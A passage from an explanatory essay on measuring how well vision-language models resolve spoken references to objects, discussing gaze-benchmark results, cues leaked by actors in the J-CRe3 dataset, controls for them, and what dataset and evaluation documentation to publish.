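| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 94% | 88% | 76% |
| Gaze-LLE, a specialised gaze model | 78% | 67% | 47% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 46% | 31% |
| Guessing | 50% | 33% | 25% |

When the actor's head and eyes pointed to different objects and there were more than two objects, GPT-5.2 chose the object in front of the head more often than the one the actor was looking at. Gaze-LLE was right in only 15.7% of the test photographs in which head and eyes disagreed, compared with 62.8% when they agreed. The lower score is below chance because Gaze-LLE was following the head to the wrong object, whereas a model that merely couldn't see the eyes would have guessed. Yet Gaze-LLE had matched people on an earlier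 benchmark of internet photographs, where the direction of the head is often enough to identify what someone is looking at.

The 59 people saw only photographs with natural head positions, so the study doesn't show how well people do when the head and eyes point in different directions. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Zhang and colleagues also trained Gaze-LLE further on 70% of their photographs, including the pilot set. Its accuracy rose to 34.2% on photographs where head and eyes pointed in different directions, and from 65.2% to 76.8% on natural poses. Because they split the photographs at random, the test set may have contained near-copies of training photographs, and the gain on new people and rooms could be smaller. Still, the result suggests that recordings with conflicting cues are useful for training as well as testing.

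For acted video, the director could have the robot actor hold one of four cups while the master asks for one of them. The director should choose the held cup at random. If it were always wrong, a model could learn to rule it out and guess correctly among the other three a third of the time. With a random choice, the held cup is the right one a quarter of the time, so a model does no better than guessing if it picks the held cup or rules it out.

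### Whether the controls spoil the behaviour

An actor who stares at a mark and holds a random cup isn't behaving naturally. *Considerations for Minimizing Data Collection Biases for Eliciting Natural Behavior (2023)*, which discusses recording people with robots, reports that natural interactions contain contradictory phrases and attempts to repair misunderstandings, and that such behaviour is hard to produce in a laboratory. It lists the wording of the instructions, the practice session, background noise and the robot's appearance among the things that could affect participants. A partner who stands frozen would presumably affect them too.

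But for reference resolution, mainly the master has to behave naturally, because the master stands in for the future user. The robot actor stands in for a machine that has not yet worked out which cup to fetch. If the actor glances at the cup halfway through the sentence, the glance is natural for a person but misleading about the robot. J-CRe3 also has little spontaneity to lose, since both actors were performing a script.

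The objection is stronger when the dataset has a second purpose. Ko and colleagues recorded their "robot" students so that a robot could learn to bow and shake hands, which it could not have learned from a student who held still. The objection is also stronger when the master is an ordinary person choosing their own words, because people adapt to their partner. A master who gets no reaction may repeat the request or describe the cup in more detail, which makes the reference easier to resolve. Dataset makers can measure this effect by recording some sessions with the controls and some without, then comparing the length of the requests and the share that use pronouns or omit the object.

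If controlled dialogues differ a lot from freely recorded ones, the maker can record most of the dataset freely and apply strict controls only to the test dialogues. Dialogues with conflicting cues are better placed in a separate diagnostic set. Zhang and colleagues say they lack data on how often people look far to the side of where their heads are pointing, and they present their photographs as a test of one skill rather than of everyday performance.

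### After recording: choosing what to test on

The remaining controls don't touch the actors' behaviour, and most of them would work on J-CRe3 as it is.

#### Early frames

The tester can score only frames from before the actor's response, as Ueda and colleagues advise. This control works best when the actor doesn't know the script. Its main drawback is that it leaves less data. Restricting their timing test to the first half of each utterance would leave 305 of 825 cases. If the cases were independent, the 95% interval for Recall@1 would widen from about ±3.3 percentage points to ±5.4.

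#### New instructions

Testers can also write new instructions for existing frames, as Cecchinato and colleagues did for JAG-D. They should choose the target at random. This method is cheap, but the new request won't fit the original conversation.

#### Held and unheld targets

If the actor is usually holding the target, the tester can change how much each group of frames counts. Suppose the actor is holding an object in 200 test frames. It is the target in 160 of them, and the model gets 144 of those right (0.90). In the other 40, the target is something else and the model gets 16 right (0.40). The plain score is 160/200 = 0.80. If each frame has four plausible objects, the held one should be the target a quarter of the time, which gives

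0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.525.

Weighting keeps every frame, but 40 frames determine most of the result, so the 95% interval grows from about ±5.5 points to about ±11. Even if nobody uses the weighted score, the gap between 0.90 and 0.40 should appear beside the average as a warning.

#### A small test set from a real robot

Using a real robot is the most direct check, and it may be easier than it sounds. To test reference resolution before the response, the robot only has to stand in the room with its camera running while a person makes a request. It doesn't have to pour water or tape a box, and an assistant can wheel it to a new position between requests. Annotators then ask the person which object they meant and draw its bounding box.

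J-CRe3's nine test dialogues contain 160 direct references in 1,358 seconds. At that rate, 200 references would take less than half an hour of conversation, though setting up the scenes would take much longer.

A set of that size can reveal only a large gap. The larger model of Ueda and colleagues had a Recall@1 of 0.41 on 407 acted cases. Its true score on 200 robot references would have to be about 12 points lower for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A gap could also come from the robot's camera or the new rooms. To separate these causes, the researchers could place an informed actor's head camera next to the robot and record the same requests from both.

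### What to publish with the dataset

Researchers who reuse an acted dataset can't see what the actors knew, so its makers have to report it. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every dataset come with a document on its purpose, contents, collection and suitable uses, like the datasheet for an electronic component. The proposed questions cover who took part in the collection, what errors or noise the data contain, and whether anything about the collection could affect later uses. An actor cue fits under the last of these, but none of the questions is specifically about what the actors knew.

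Gebru and colleagues expect makers to adapt the questions to their field. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security (2025)* does so for security and argues that the standard datasheet needs only a few additional questions. Acted recordings probably need about eight. Here they are with answers for J-CRe3, as a model for other datasets:

| Question | Answer for J-CRe3 |
| --- | --- |
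| When did the person playing the robot learn each request? | Before recording. The actors memorised the script as far as possible. |
| Who else in the scene knew the answer? | The actor playing the master, from the same script. |
| What does the camera follow? | The robot actor's head, through a wide-angle lens. |
| Which frames count towards the score? | One per second, from the start of an utterance to the start of the next. |
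| How does Recall@1 change with time? | First half 0.361 (95% interval 0.31 to 0.41), second half 0.366 (0.31 to 0.42), afterwards 0.313 (0.25 to 0.38). The intervals treat cases as independent. |
| What does a model score without the words? | Not yet measured. This should include a trained picture-only model, the centre-box rule and the hand-contact rule. |
| Which cues are known? | The robot actor looks at, approaches and picks up requested objects, possibly before the request. No labels mark these moments. |
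| What should nobody conclude from the score? | That a robot without an informed person behind the camera would find the same share of objects. |

The first question should discourage a yes-or-no answer, as Gebru and colleagues' questions do. If it were "Was the actor blinded?", the answer could be yes for an actor who hadn't read the script but had watched a failed first take. Gebru and colleagues also recommend reading the questions before collecting any data, which is good advice here because nobody can reliably reconstruct a year later who had seen which script.

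#### Separating the dataset from the evaluation

Some of these answers describe how a team scored its models. Inadumi and colleagues, for example, used the same recordings as Ueda and colleagues but stopped them at the end of each utterance. The answers about frames, timing and baselines therefore belong in a document that accompanies each evaluation.

*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) provides a reporting form with 27 questions, some mandatory and some optional. The form has space for simple baselines, known limitations and "confound controls". These controls include negative controls, which should not improve performance, and minimal pairs, which differ in one respect. A frame with the actor's hand painted out would make a minimal pair with the original.

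A long form may put off small teams. *Evaluation Cards (2026)* is more permissive and treats a partly completed record as useful because its structure still allows comparison. For an acted dataset, if a team had time to answer only one question, the first in the table would be the best choice. Answering it takes almost no effort and lets later users know whether they can trust the early frames.

#### Whether the score measures what it claims to

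Disclosure doesn't make a score valid. Gebru and colleagues write that a datasheet does not demonstrate that a test measures what it is supposed to measure (construct validity), though it may contain enough information to reveal that the test doesn't. The published answers for J-CRe3 do roughly that, giving readers good reason to doubt the score without showing how far off it is.

Many benchmarks have similar gaps. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. So Ueda and colleagues did more than many by raising a threat to their own benchmark and publishing the counts needed to calculate intervals. Bean and colleagues recommend checking whether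 a model's failures correlate with something other than the intended skill. For J-CRe3, this would mean checking whether errors cluster in frames where the actor is holding the wrong object or nothing.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 53 models ranked on 56 benchmarks. If two benchmarks measure the same skill, they should rank the models in a similar order. Rankings on one test of social bias, scored by accuracy, resembled rankings on reasoning tests more than rankings on other bias tests.

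The same method could help with acted data. A researcher would rank a few dozen models on three tasks: the acted benchmark, requests recorded with a real robot, and drawing a box around whatever the actor is holding. If the ranking on the acted benchmark were closer to the held-object ranking than to the robot ranking, the benchmark would probably be measuring attention to hands. A second acted dataset would be a poor substitute for the robot recordings, since two acted datasets could agree just because both have informed actors. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with a similar design sometimes agree more closely than benchmarks for the same concept.

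#### Results for every frame

Other researchers can't run most of these checks if only averages are reported. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases (2026)* argues that researchers can't easily work out what drives a benchmark score without results for each test item. For acted video, a useful release would list the model's highest-ranked boxes for every phrase and frame, the time since the phrase began, and whether the actor's hand was touching the target, another object or nothing.

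The first two come directly from the evaluation, but the last needs a person, or software that a person checks. At ten seconds per case, labelling the 825 cases in Ueda and colleagues' timing test would take a little over two hours.
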